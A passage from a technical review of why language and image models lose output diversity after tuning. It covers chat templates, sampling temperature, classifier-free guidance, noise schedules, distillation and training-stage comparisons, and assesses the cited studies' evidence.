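| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.29 | 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 2.61 | 4.34 |

Across all nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. (The paper describes the book scores as normalised entropies, which could not exceed 1, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.)

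Yun and colleagues also tested two intermediate formats. One kept the layout of the template but replaced the markers with meaningless strings that the model had never seen in training, and the other used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both restored some variety, the plain words more than the meaningless strings, but neither matched the bare instruction. The special tokens therefore matter less than whether the prompt looks like a conversation. When the researchers asked for variety inside the template, one Llama model's score for news topics rose from 0.32 to 1.58, almost as high as with the bare instruction, but its score for books fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

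Some of the extra variety may be worthless. A tuned model given a bare instruction may continue it like the opening of a document instead of answering, and this digression would raise a diversity score based on distance in meaning. Yun and colleagues found that quality fell without the template. A small Llama model that they fine-tuned with the template scored 39.4% on school maths problems when prompted with it and 23.9% when prompted without it. On general questions, a reward model also rated the answers to templated prompts higher.

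They then fine-tuned the same base model on bare instructions, without markers. If markers only remind a model of its tuning, this model should have become narrow on bare instructions. It largely did on two short-story tasks, scoring 0.40 on one of them, compared with 0.36 for the templated model with its template and 0.47 for that model without it. But it stayed varied on factual questions, scoring 0.72 on one set, compared with 0.50 for the templated model with its template. It scored 43.6% in maths, so the earlier drop in quality came from the mismatch between training and use, not from the absence of markers.

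The template is the same whether the user wants a story or a recipe, so it cannot by itself favour the name Elara over Nadia. It brings out whatever the model learnt from the examples that followed the template's markers in training. Yun and colleagues did not count particular phrases, and a model without its template might write more varied stories but still often call the heroine Elara.

### Stock openings and the branching factor

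The gap in variety between a base model and its tuned version is widest at the start of an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures variety with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. If *H* is the entropy of a whole answer and *N* is its length in tokens, the branching factor is *e*^(*H*/*N*), which is the *N*th root of the effective number of outputs.

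A small branching factor can still allow many different texts. At 1.2, a 100-token answer has 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, equally likely versions. But those versions may differ only in wording, because the measure counts two phrasings of the same idea as different outputs.

In tests on Llama models, tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the first few positions it could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew longer, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the model building on what it has already written, while tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

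One proposal is that tuning works largely by making certain opening words more likely. A base model is trained on many kinds of document, and those that begin with "Sure" tend to continue in a limited number of ways. On this view, a tuned model does not need to learn a new way of writing, because the stock opening leads to low-variety continuations that the base model could already produce.

In a test of this idea, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote answers, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model gave no next token a high probability. Most of these interventions came near the beginning, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards. The small model's words could hardly have added new abilities to the large one, so the low-variety continuations must already have been available in the base model. This agrees with the finding that verbalized sampling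 can recover varied answers.

The experiment is less conclusive about how much the opening words matter. The tuned model intervened where the base model's next-word probabilities were most spread out, and any model with more concentrated probabilities might have made the text less varied at those points. A stricter test would have the base model continue a stock opening and a human-written one of the same length, without further intervention, and compare how varied the continuations are.

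Opening words, unlike the template, could explain why particular phrases recur. If documents that start with "Great question!" often end with an offer of further help, making the first phrase common would make the second common too, even without a separate reward for it. But Yang and colleagues counted plausible continuations without examining their content. Their account also doesn't explain why "Sure" became the usual opening, so a full explanation still depends on the tuning data and the rewards.

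### Temperature and truncation

The sampler can concentrate output on the most likely tokens even when the model's probabilities are reasonable. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens. A common method, top-*p* sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least *p*.

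Suppose a story has reached the word "Princess", and the model gives a probability of 90% to "Elara", 8% to "Nadia" and 2% to "the", which would be a mistake here.

| Setting | "Elara" | "Nadia" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Temperature 1, top-*p* of 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A low temperature or truncation makes a common name appear in almost every output. Neither can make Nadia the most likely name if it wasn't already, because both keep the tokens in the same order of probability. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation removes this cause. Janus found repetition in text-davinci-002 at a temperature of 1, and Kirk and colleagues measured a loss of variety after RLHF at the same temperature, so the effect doesn't require a low temperature.

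Raising the temperature above 1 can increase the chance of a mistake more than the chance of a good alternative. In the last column of the table, doubling the temperature makes the good alternative 2.6 times as likely and the mistake five times as likely. Mistakes also accumulate. If 20 successive tokens each carried the same risk, the chance of getting through all of them without an error would fall from 67% to 11%.

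Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse this problem using precision, the share of a model's outputs that would be plausible as human text, and recall, the share of human text that the model's outputs cover. Random gibberish has high entropy but no recall, so recall is the better measure of useful variety. They argue that grammar and meaning rule out nearly every token at most positions, but a model gives every token some probability. Using a strong model as a guide, they estimated that 90% of the probability falls on about 4% of the vocabulary in stories and 0.03% in programming solutions. A high temperature moves probability to the tokens that do not fit, which are the great majority.

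They prove that, in a simplified case, raising the temperature may increase recall at first but must eventually reduce it, usually to below its level at a temperature of 1. A toy arithmetic task followed this pattern. With stories and programs, recall rose little or not at all before it fell.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar limit. An OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data. At that temperature, its text was as varied as the data but less plausible by two measures.

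Sampler settings affect tuned models even less because these models have fewer plausible alternatives to sample. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature added much less variety with the chat template than without it. Yang and colleagues tested models on a set of science questions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing truncation. The base version of Llama-3-70B lost 18.6% of its accuracy, and the tuned version lost 3.3%. The difference was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, with the base version losing 31.5% and the tuned version 19.8%.

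Verine and colleagues conclude that developers have to train for coverage first and can then lower the temperature if they want fewer mistakes. They changed the training loss to give more weight to human text that the model would otherwise neglect. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on stories, recall rose from 8.9% to 12.6%, while precision stayed at about 81%. For a larger Llama model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83% to 57%. The new losses could also make training less stable. The gains in recall show that the missing variety depends on the probabilities the model learnt. A temperature setting applies equally to every context, so it cannot make a heroine's name more varied without also making grammatical errors more likely.

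### A shared shift in the hidden states

The last candidate cause is a common shift in the network's hidden states. At each position, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the output layer converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If training moved all the hidden states in the same direction, some tokens would get a higher score in every context.

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) show that preference tuning can cause such a shift and that an extreme shift ruins the model. They trained models to rank several answers to the same prompt, using a loss that depends only on the differences between the answers' scores. A shift that lowers all the scores by about the same amount barely changes those differences, so the loss does almost nothing to stop it from growing. Eventually the shift raises one token's score above those of the tokens that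 would normally come next.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B learnt to rank responses to driving situations by how serious their consequences would be. It put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But when asked to generate text, it mostly repeated the fragment "textt". The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models, although some needed up to six times as much training.

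Two interventions support the claim that the shift is the cause. When Li and colleagues added the shift to an unmodified base model, the same token dominated the output on every test prompt, while random shifts of equal size had no such effect. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect on the token scores of a collapsed model, the share of degenerate outputs fell from 100% to zero.

Repeating "textt" is not a stylistic cliché, because these models had stopped producing sentences. Two of the 14 models cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash" instead of repeating a single token, but their language had also broken down. The main experiments also used an unusually demanding loss. It kept pushing until the better answer's average log-probability per token was about 42 higher than the worse one's, while ordinary DPO stops at a difference of about 0.3. Standard DPO did not collapse even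 with three times the usual amount of training.

A milder version of the mechanism might still contribute to some clichés. The shift was also present in the healthy DPO models, and supervised fine-tuning alone produced one that raised individual token scores by up to 3.4. An increase of 3.4 multiplies a token's odds against an unaffected alternative by about 30, which would be enough to make an uncommon word conspicuous. Li and colleagues did not check whether the shift raised the scores of ordinary words such as "nuanced", but anyone with the weights of a base model and its tuned version could check by computing the average shift and listing the tokens it raises most.

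Such a shift would explain single words better than sentence frames, since "not X but Y" is spread over many tokens that are common anyway. It should also raise a word's score in every kind of text, so it would not produce the pattern Boggia found, in which Claude models overused the contrast figure in speeches but underused it in informal answers.

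## Lower-level causes in images: guidance, noise schedules and shortened sampling

A low temperature makes a chatbot's text more uniform but less prone to mistakes, and developers of image generators wanted a similar control. The obvious equivalent was to reduce the random noise in a diffusion model's sampling steps, but when Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol tried this, the pictures became blurry. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method that became standard. Like a low temperature, it reduces variety to improve quality, but it can also change which traits are most common.

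### What guidance does to the odds

During training, developers remove the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the software makes both estimates and combines them:

guided estimate = *u* + *w*(*c* − *u*).

Here *u* is the estimate without the prompt, *c* is the estimate with it, and *w* is the strength of guidance. At *w* = 1 the result is simply *c*. Higher values overshoot *c*, exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes. A common default is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans number their scale from zero, so this would be 6.5 in their paper.)

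The noise estimate indicates which small changes would make a picture more probable. In mathematical terms, it is proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities, so the guided estimate aims at a distribution proportional to *p*(*x* | prompt)^*w* × *p*(*x*)^(1 − *w*), where *x* is a picture. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

*p*(*x*) × *p*(prompt | *x*)^*w*.

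The last factor is the probability that a picture has the prompt as its caption. Suppose two pictures are equally common overall, but one is 1.5 times as likely to have that caption. Without guidance, the model would generate them 60% and 40% of the time. At *w* = 7.5, the advantage grows to 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1, and the better match makes up 95% of the output. The effective number of outputs falls from 1.96 to 1.20.

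Guidance favours pictures that are distinctive of the prompt, even if they are not the most common ones for it. If 40% of portraits had blurred backgrounds, compared with 20% of all pictures, then by the formula 40% of generated portraits would have them at *w* = 1, 64% at 2, 83% at 3 and 99.7% at 7.5. Lowering the temperature could never make a minority trait nearly universal in this way. But if blurred backgrounds were just as common in other pictures as in portraits, guidance would leave their share at 40%. The formula can therefore explain clichés tied to a subject much better than a finish that appears on every subject.

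### Why real samplers miss the target

Real samplers only approximate the ideal these figures describe. At every step, the software applies the formula to noisy versions of the two distributions, and combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from adding noise to the intended combination. In 2024 Arwen Bradley and Preetum Nakkiran showed that two common samplers produce different distributions under the same guidance, and that neither matches the target. *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves that in a simple mixture, strong guidance pushes samples away from the most typical pictures that fit the prompt and towards the edge of their range. Ho and Salimans note that both estimates come from an imperfect network, so the difference between them need not correspond to any consistent *p*(prompt | *x*).

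In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate the effects of guidance in a simplified model, where pictures without a prompt form one broad cluster and pictures for a given prompt form several narrower ones. Guidance exaggerates whatever separates each narrower cluster from the overall average, which makes pictures resemble caricatures of their subject. If two clusters lie at −3 and 3 on some scale, a guidance strength of 3 moves them to about −8 and 8. Guidance also draws the output towards the one picture that the sampler would produce if it started from zeros instead of random noise, which could make compositions repeat.

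They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent image model, using prompts that produced two versions of a picture about equally often without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated 512 pictures for each prompt at each guidance strength. As guidance increased, more of the pictures matched the version predicted by the zero-noise picture, though the other version still appeared even at high strengths. The prediction was only approximate because starting from exact zeros often produced a badly distorted image, so the researchers had to use noise with its coarse structure removed.

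### Saturated colour and mixed evidence on variety

The effect on colour is easier to see. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) describes oversaturation as a common result of guidance above 1. A generator that works directly on pixels might use −1 for black and 1 for white. If it predicts a brightness of 0.1 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is above the value for white. When many pixels overshoot like this, the picture has harsh contrast and little detail in its brightest areas.

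In *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose shrinking the guided output until its values are as spread out as they are without guidance. The full correction made pictures look too plain, so they recommend applying about 70% of it. If guidance had doubled the spread, this partial correction would reduce it to 1.3 times the unguided level. Guidance could therefore cause some of the brightness and saturation that people associate with AI pictures, alongside any effect of aesthetic tuning.

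Evidence that guidance reduces variety is less consistent. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) measured variety using recall and the Vendi score. Recall here is the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated ones. The Vendi score is the effective number of different pictures in a set, calculated from how similar they are to each other. Lowering guidance from 7 to 2 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised recall from 26% to 51% on prompts naming everyday objects and animals, and raised the Vendi score for ten pictures per prompt from 1.71 to 2.05.

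With a set of photo captions, however, recall rose from 25% to 43% while the Vendi score fell from 2.29 to 1.83. In a separate test of Stable Diffusion 3, the Vendi score rose from 2.5 to 4.2 as guidance increased from 3 to 10, but recall never exceeded 6%. The exaggeration that Pfrommer and colleagues describe might explain this, because it would push pictures further apart without making them cover more of what real photographs show. Whether guidance "reduces diversity" therefore depends on the measure, and neither recall nor the Vendi score measures how often particular clichés appear.

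### Medium brightness and the noise schedule

Up to version 2.1, Stable Diffusion always made pictures of medium brightness, even when users asked for a solid black background. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to the noise schedule.

Developers trained the model at 1,000 noise levels. At the highest level, the network should have seen nothing but noise. Instead, it saw

0.068 × picture + 0.998 × noise.

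The trace of the picture left in the noise is too faint to reveal objects, but it can reveal average brightness because random noise largely cancels out when averaged over a whole picture and brightness does not. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 positions. Averaged over that grid, the noise is typically within about 0.016 of zero, while a picture with an average value of 0.5 still contributes 0.034. The network could therefore learn to estimate the finished picture's brightness from the average of its input.

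To generate an image, the software started from pure noise, which has an average close to zero. The network had learnt to associate that average with medium brightness, so it produced a medium-bright picture whatever the prompt. Some samplers made the mismatch worse by skipping the highest noise level. With ten steps, for instance, they started at level 901, where the network had been trained on images that showed through the noise even more.

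Lin and colleagues adjusted the schedule so that it ended in pure noise, and made the sampler start there. They also changed what the network predicts, since estimating the noise is trivial when the input contains nothing else, and added their correction for guidance. Then they trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same pictures, one with these changes and one without. Only the corrected copy could make very dark and very bright pictures. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones, was also slightly better (21.66 against 22.96). Because both copies had the same training data, the data cannot explain the difference in brightness.

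The researchers describe the corrected pictures as darker and "more cinematic", a look the flaw had prevented the model from producing. Kamali and colleagues later listed this look, now a cliché, among the signs of AI images.

Developers have since dealt with the problem in several ways. Stable Diffusion's schedule stopped when the noise was about 15 times as strong as the picture. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a model whose schedule goes up to 20,000 times, although its developers found that somewhere between 136 and 317 times was enough to stop the leak. Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, use flow matching, which trains the network on blends ranging from pure noise to the finished picture. Training and generation therefore start from the same kind of input, so the old flaw cannot explain the look of these models.

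### Layouts that settle in the first steps

When sampling starts from pure noise, the first input contains no information about the picture to be made, as Lin and colleagues point out. The prediction with the lowest expected error is therefore the average of all pictures that fit the prompt, whatever the noise. Their corrected model's first predictions were nearly identical for different seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise), and differences appeared only from the second step.

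Kwon and colleagues argue that modern models stay too close to this shared average for too long. Each small patch of the picture has a hidden state, as each token does in a language model. They averaged the hidden states over all the patches in each image and compared these averages across 100 seeds per prompt in Stable Diffusion 3. Similarity across seeds, where 1 means that two averages point in exactly the same direction, was 0.975 in the first five steps, 0.893 in the middle and 0.756 near the end. The shared average also made up about half of the signal's strength in the early steps, compared with 30% later.

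Layout forms during the same early steps. Kwon and colleagues propose that the strong common signal keeps layouts similar across seeds, and that later steps mostly add detail. They call this lock-in. The common signal survives averaging because it is similar in most pictures that fit a prompt, whereas details such as a bird's position or a rock's texture vary and cancel out.

To test the idea, they weakened the average in one layer of the network during the first 15–20% of the steps and changed nothing else. Suppose three patches have values of 9, 10 and 11. Their average is 10, and halving it subtracts 5 from each value, giving 4, 5 and 6. The patches still differ by the same amounts, but those differences are now larger relative to the values. The table shows the results for ten pictures of each of 1,000 everyday objects and animals.

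| Model | Recall, normal | Recall, average weakened | Vendi score, normal | Vendi score, average weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 1.71 | 2.33 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.88 | 2.26 |
| SANA1.5 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 2.20 |

All three models produced more varied pictures by both measures, and a standard score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell by 2% or less. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) fell from 86% to 81%. Weakening the average for longer reduced precision more. In a test on photo captions, applying the change to the first quarter of the steps raised recall from 25% to 58% but lowered precision from 82% to 59%.

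This intervention is better evidence of a cause than the similarity figures, which show only a correlation. Kwon and colleagues also strengthened the average, which hardly changed the layouts, so not every disturbance of this signal has the same effect. A stricter control would weaken some other part of the hidden states by an equal amount. Their mathematical argument adds less. It shows that if two seeds differ by only ε after the early steps, their averages can differ by at most ε × exp(*L*(1 − *t*)) at the end, where *t* is the fraction of the process completed and *L* limits how fast small differences can grow. With *t* = 0.15, the difference can grow about fivefold if *L* is 2 but nearly 5,000-fold if *L* is 10, so the bound rules out a recovery of variety only if *L* is small.

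Lock-in can explain why ten pictures for one prompt share a composition, but which composition they share depends on the pictures and captions the model learnt from.

### Fewer steps, less variety

Full sampling is slow, so developers often distil a model. They train a copy, the student, to produce in a few steps the kind of picture that the original, the teacher, produces in dozens. Krea's eight-step version of Krea 2 is one example. If the first step already settles much of the layout, pictures from different seeds have little opportunity to diverge when the student takes only a few large steps.

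According to *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026), a distilled model may make realistic pictures for a wide range of prompts and still return nearly the same picture for different seeds of one prompt. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that distilled models established much of an image's composition in a single step, while the original models needed about 30% of their steps to reach a similar point.

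*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers found that most of the loss of variety occurred in the student's first step. They then added a small correction to that step, leaving the student's weights and later steps unchanged. On one measure of visual difference, the corrected student's pictures were more varied than those of its 28-step teacher, although some measures of quality suffered on other models.

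The correction was the same for every prompt and seed, so it could not have supplied the variety itself. The student must still have been able to turn different noise into different pictures once its first step stopped suppressing the differences. Kwon and colleagues' method also increased variety in a distilled Stable Diffusion 3.5, but less than in the full models. The Vendi score rose from 1.38 to 1.64 and recall from 38% to 43%.

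Distillation can also make images more alike after the usual tuning is over. The student model learns from the teacher's behaviour and can become less varied than the teacher without new human preferences. But similarity between seeds doesn't show whether the student uses golden light or glossy skin more often than its teacher. Testing that would require counting these traits in pictures from both models for the same prompts.

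### Variety that a different prompt can recover

Changing the prompt can restore variety without changing the image generator. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite one prompt as several. The user says what should vary, such as a dog's breed or the arrangement of people around a table, and the language model writes a different prompt for each picture. The generators included Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a distilled FLUX model.

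Across 405 requests from 58 participants, the rewritten prompts produced pictures that were, on average over four models, 2.3 times as varied in the requested respect as pictures made from the original prompt with different noise for each one. The rewriting reduced the match to the original prompt by less than 2%. All the pictures in a rewritten-prompt set started from the same noise, so every difference between them came from the wording.

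The alternatives were still available in the model, as with verbalized sampling in text. The result provides less evidence about lock-in, because a prompt that specifies a different arrangement of people changes the average picture that all the seeds are drawn towards.

### When a captioner and an image generator feed each other

An image generator's defaults can also build up when its output becomes the next input. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt and the captioning model LLaVA describe it, then used the description as the next prompt. They repeated this cycle 100 times from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts, at each of seven LLaVA temperatures, for 700 runs.

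Subjects drifted quickly. One run began with a prime minister studying plans for a peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Many runs ended with similar subjects, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". A higher temperature made successive descriptions differ more, but runs still ended with the same kinds of subjects.

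They grouped the 700 final descriptions into 12 clusters, but that number is imprecise. The clustering method always returns groups, and the researchers chose how many with a rule of thumb. The same procedure gave between 14 and 20 clusters at individual temperatures, even though each of those sets had only 100 descriptions. Some of the 12 clusters are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The recurring lighthouses and cathedrals are better evidence of convergence than the number of clusters.

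Neither model's weights changed during the runs, so the convergence can't be model collapse, which requires training on earlier output. It shows that two fixed models can reduce varied prompts to a narrow set of pictures. But the models' existing biases were present throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining data, later tuning and sampler settings. The main runs all used guidance at 7.5, and repeating them at lower strengths would show whether guidance contributes.

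Repetition also magnifies small tendencies. Suppose that in each round, 5% of the pictures without a lighthouse gain one, and 0.5% of those with a lighthouse lose it. If no picture has a lighthouse at the start, 5% will have one after the first round and about 91% after a hundred. The final share is a poor measure of how often the generator would add a lighthouse to an ordinary request.

The captioner may be responsible for much of the drift. Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in no more than 50 words. That wording encourages dramatic language, and the limit forces the model to leave out details, which the image generator fills in with its defaults. When the researchers tried every pairing of four captioners with four image generators, the choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to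 the next, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%, which was indistinguishable from chance. These figures concern the speed of the drift, and a similar analysis of the final subjects might give a different answer.

The paper attributes the convergence partly to "fundamental architectural constraints", but its experiments did not vary the training data, so they cannot distinguish a limit of the architecture from a pattern learnt from the data. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze puts more weight on the data, saying that the models reflect what people tend to photograph. In some runs of 1,000 rounds, the motif changed suddenly to another generic subject after several hundred rounds. When people pass a story or drawing along a chain from memory, the content similarly drifts towards their shared expectations, as each person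 fills the gaps with what seems familiar.

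## At which stage of training the clichés appear

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training. Researchers can give the same prompts to the base model, the model after SFT and the model after preference tuning, and see at which stage the output becomes less varied. The competing explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
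|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to demonstrations | Varied | Much narrower, with habits copied from the demonstrations | Little further change |
| Mode collapse from preference tuning | Varied | Slightly narrower | Much narrower |
| Token vocabulary | Habits already present | No change | No change |
| Chat template | Varied | Narrower, but mainly when the prompt includes the template | Much the same as after SFT |

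The stage at which clichés appear doesn't always identify their cause. A model that overfits its demonstrations and a model that accurately learns a narrow set of them would both produce less varied output after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Yang and colleagues' work on opening words also raised the possibility that tuning brings out a tendency the base model already had but seldom showed.

Base models are also hard to test fairly. When asked to name a tree, a base model may instead write another quiz question or an advertisement for a garden centre, and most measures count such digressions as variety. Comparisons with the base model therefore tend to exaggerate how much variety is lost during SFT.

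### Three training routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers tested 13 versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. Its developers had taken that base model along three routes:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models.
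- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The Think and Instruct models also went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, which included summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They mainly measured variety by using a model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaging the distance between pairs of answers. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100.

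| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss on both routes that include it, which agrees with the SFT experiments by Klypa and Cherednichenko and by Springer and colleagues. But the Instruct models' 38-point loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. Their developers started from the Think model after its SFT, when variety had already dropped to 38% of the base level, and further SFT on the broader examples raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters more than the method, though they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

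DPO removed 37% of the variety that the Instruct models still had, but only 11% of what the Think models had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had little left to lose, but that can't fully explain the difference, since these are shares of what each group had left. They also suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the chosen and rejected answers differ too little for DPO to have much effect. The two routes also used different preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. It does show that preference tuning can cause a large loss of variety after SFT has already caused one.

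The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety than it looks, because these models had not changed much in other ways either. On school maths problems, they gave the right answer 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training that barely changes the quality of a model's answers will probably not change their variety much either. RL-Zero training also included no reward for good creative writing, so we can't infer much from it about what happens when developers reward the kind of prose that raters like.

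### Different words for the same story

A second measure gave nearly the opposite result. It compares the number of distinct words and phrases in a set of answers with the number expected for that much text. For stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Both changes can happen at once because a model can tell one story in many ways. "The keeper lit the lamp as the storm closed in" and "With the gale rising, the old man climbed to the light" share hardly any words but describe the same scene. The Vendi score, this time calculated from meaning, was about 6.9 for 16 of the base model's stories, equivalent to 6.9 completely different stories, and about 2.6 for 16 from either tuned model. The judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

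Some of the rise in word variety may reflect repetition in the base model's output. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1. At low temperatures, base models tend to get stuck repeating a phrase, which reduces the number of distinct words. A tuned model that avoids these loops would score higher on word variety even if it were no more inventive.

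The stage comparison is better evidence about repeated plots and opinions than about repeated sentence patterns, because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter. They should pick up a recurring lighthouse keeper but could easily miss "not X but Y" in essays on fifty different subjects.

### Written-out reasoning and wrong answers

The Think models reason before they answer, which could itself have made their answers less varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, so that the model had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but the answers became hardly any more varied. The clearest exception was story writing, where the average distance in meaning between answers rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 lost since pretraining.

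The loss of variety therefore comes from the trained weights, not from writing out the reasoning. The test kept the chat template in place, so it can't show whether the template also contributes. Yun and colleagues found that removing the template restores some variety. The test also didn't measure how varied the reasoning itself was.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. A base model that gives six different wrong answers to a sum scores as more varied than a model that always gives the right one. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. Suppose the average distance between answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 over all answers, and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct answers. The drop among correct answers is 0.12, which is 60% of the total drop of 0.20.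 The other 40% comes from eliminating mistakes.

By this method, real narrowing made up 57% to 64% of the loss of diversity in maths, 83% on a test of following detailed instructions, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The programming figures support the view that the loss is merely quality control. Stories have no answer key, so nobody can split their loss in the same way, but choosing a heroine's name involves no obvious equivalent of the mistakes that tuning removes from maths answers.

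### One-word answers

Averages over long answers depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided this problem by asking 105 models for single words. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each, and Parikh counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first answers, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, so many of these words count as clichés.

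Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of other models' answers that match it, with a small adjustment for answers no other model gave. An answer with a 95% share scores 0.07 bits, and one with a 1% share scores 6.6. Each extra bit in a model's average score means its answers are, on average, half as common among other models. Parikh also uses the scores to compare successive releases, and they are equally useful for comparing training stages.

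To compare training stages, Parikh ran open checkpoints 20 times on each request. The table shows the share of the checkpoints' answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

All three models changed most at SFT. The largest model's average surprisal fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 at SFT, then only to 2.15 over the next two stages. Part of the first drop comes from learning to answer the request, since a base model that ignores it gives words found in no other answers. This doesn't explain the small changes after SFT, because by then every version answers the request. One-word answers leave no room for the openings, metaphors and sentence frames that preference tuning might favour,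 so the figures may understate the effect of preference tuning on longer text.

### Why two studies blame different stages

Two other studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which stage matters. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave 100 open-ended requests to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. They collected 50 answers to each request and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Average similarity was 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT and 0.80 to 0.84 after DPO. The requests that produced the most uniform answers after SFT nearly always did so later too. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is in place before any preference tuning.

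Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO instead. Liu asked models 200 factual questions, ten times each, and grouped answers with similar spelling, putting two together if at least 40% of the distinct letter pairs across both answers appeared in each. The main measure is the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group. For Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, that share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO.

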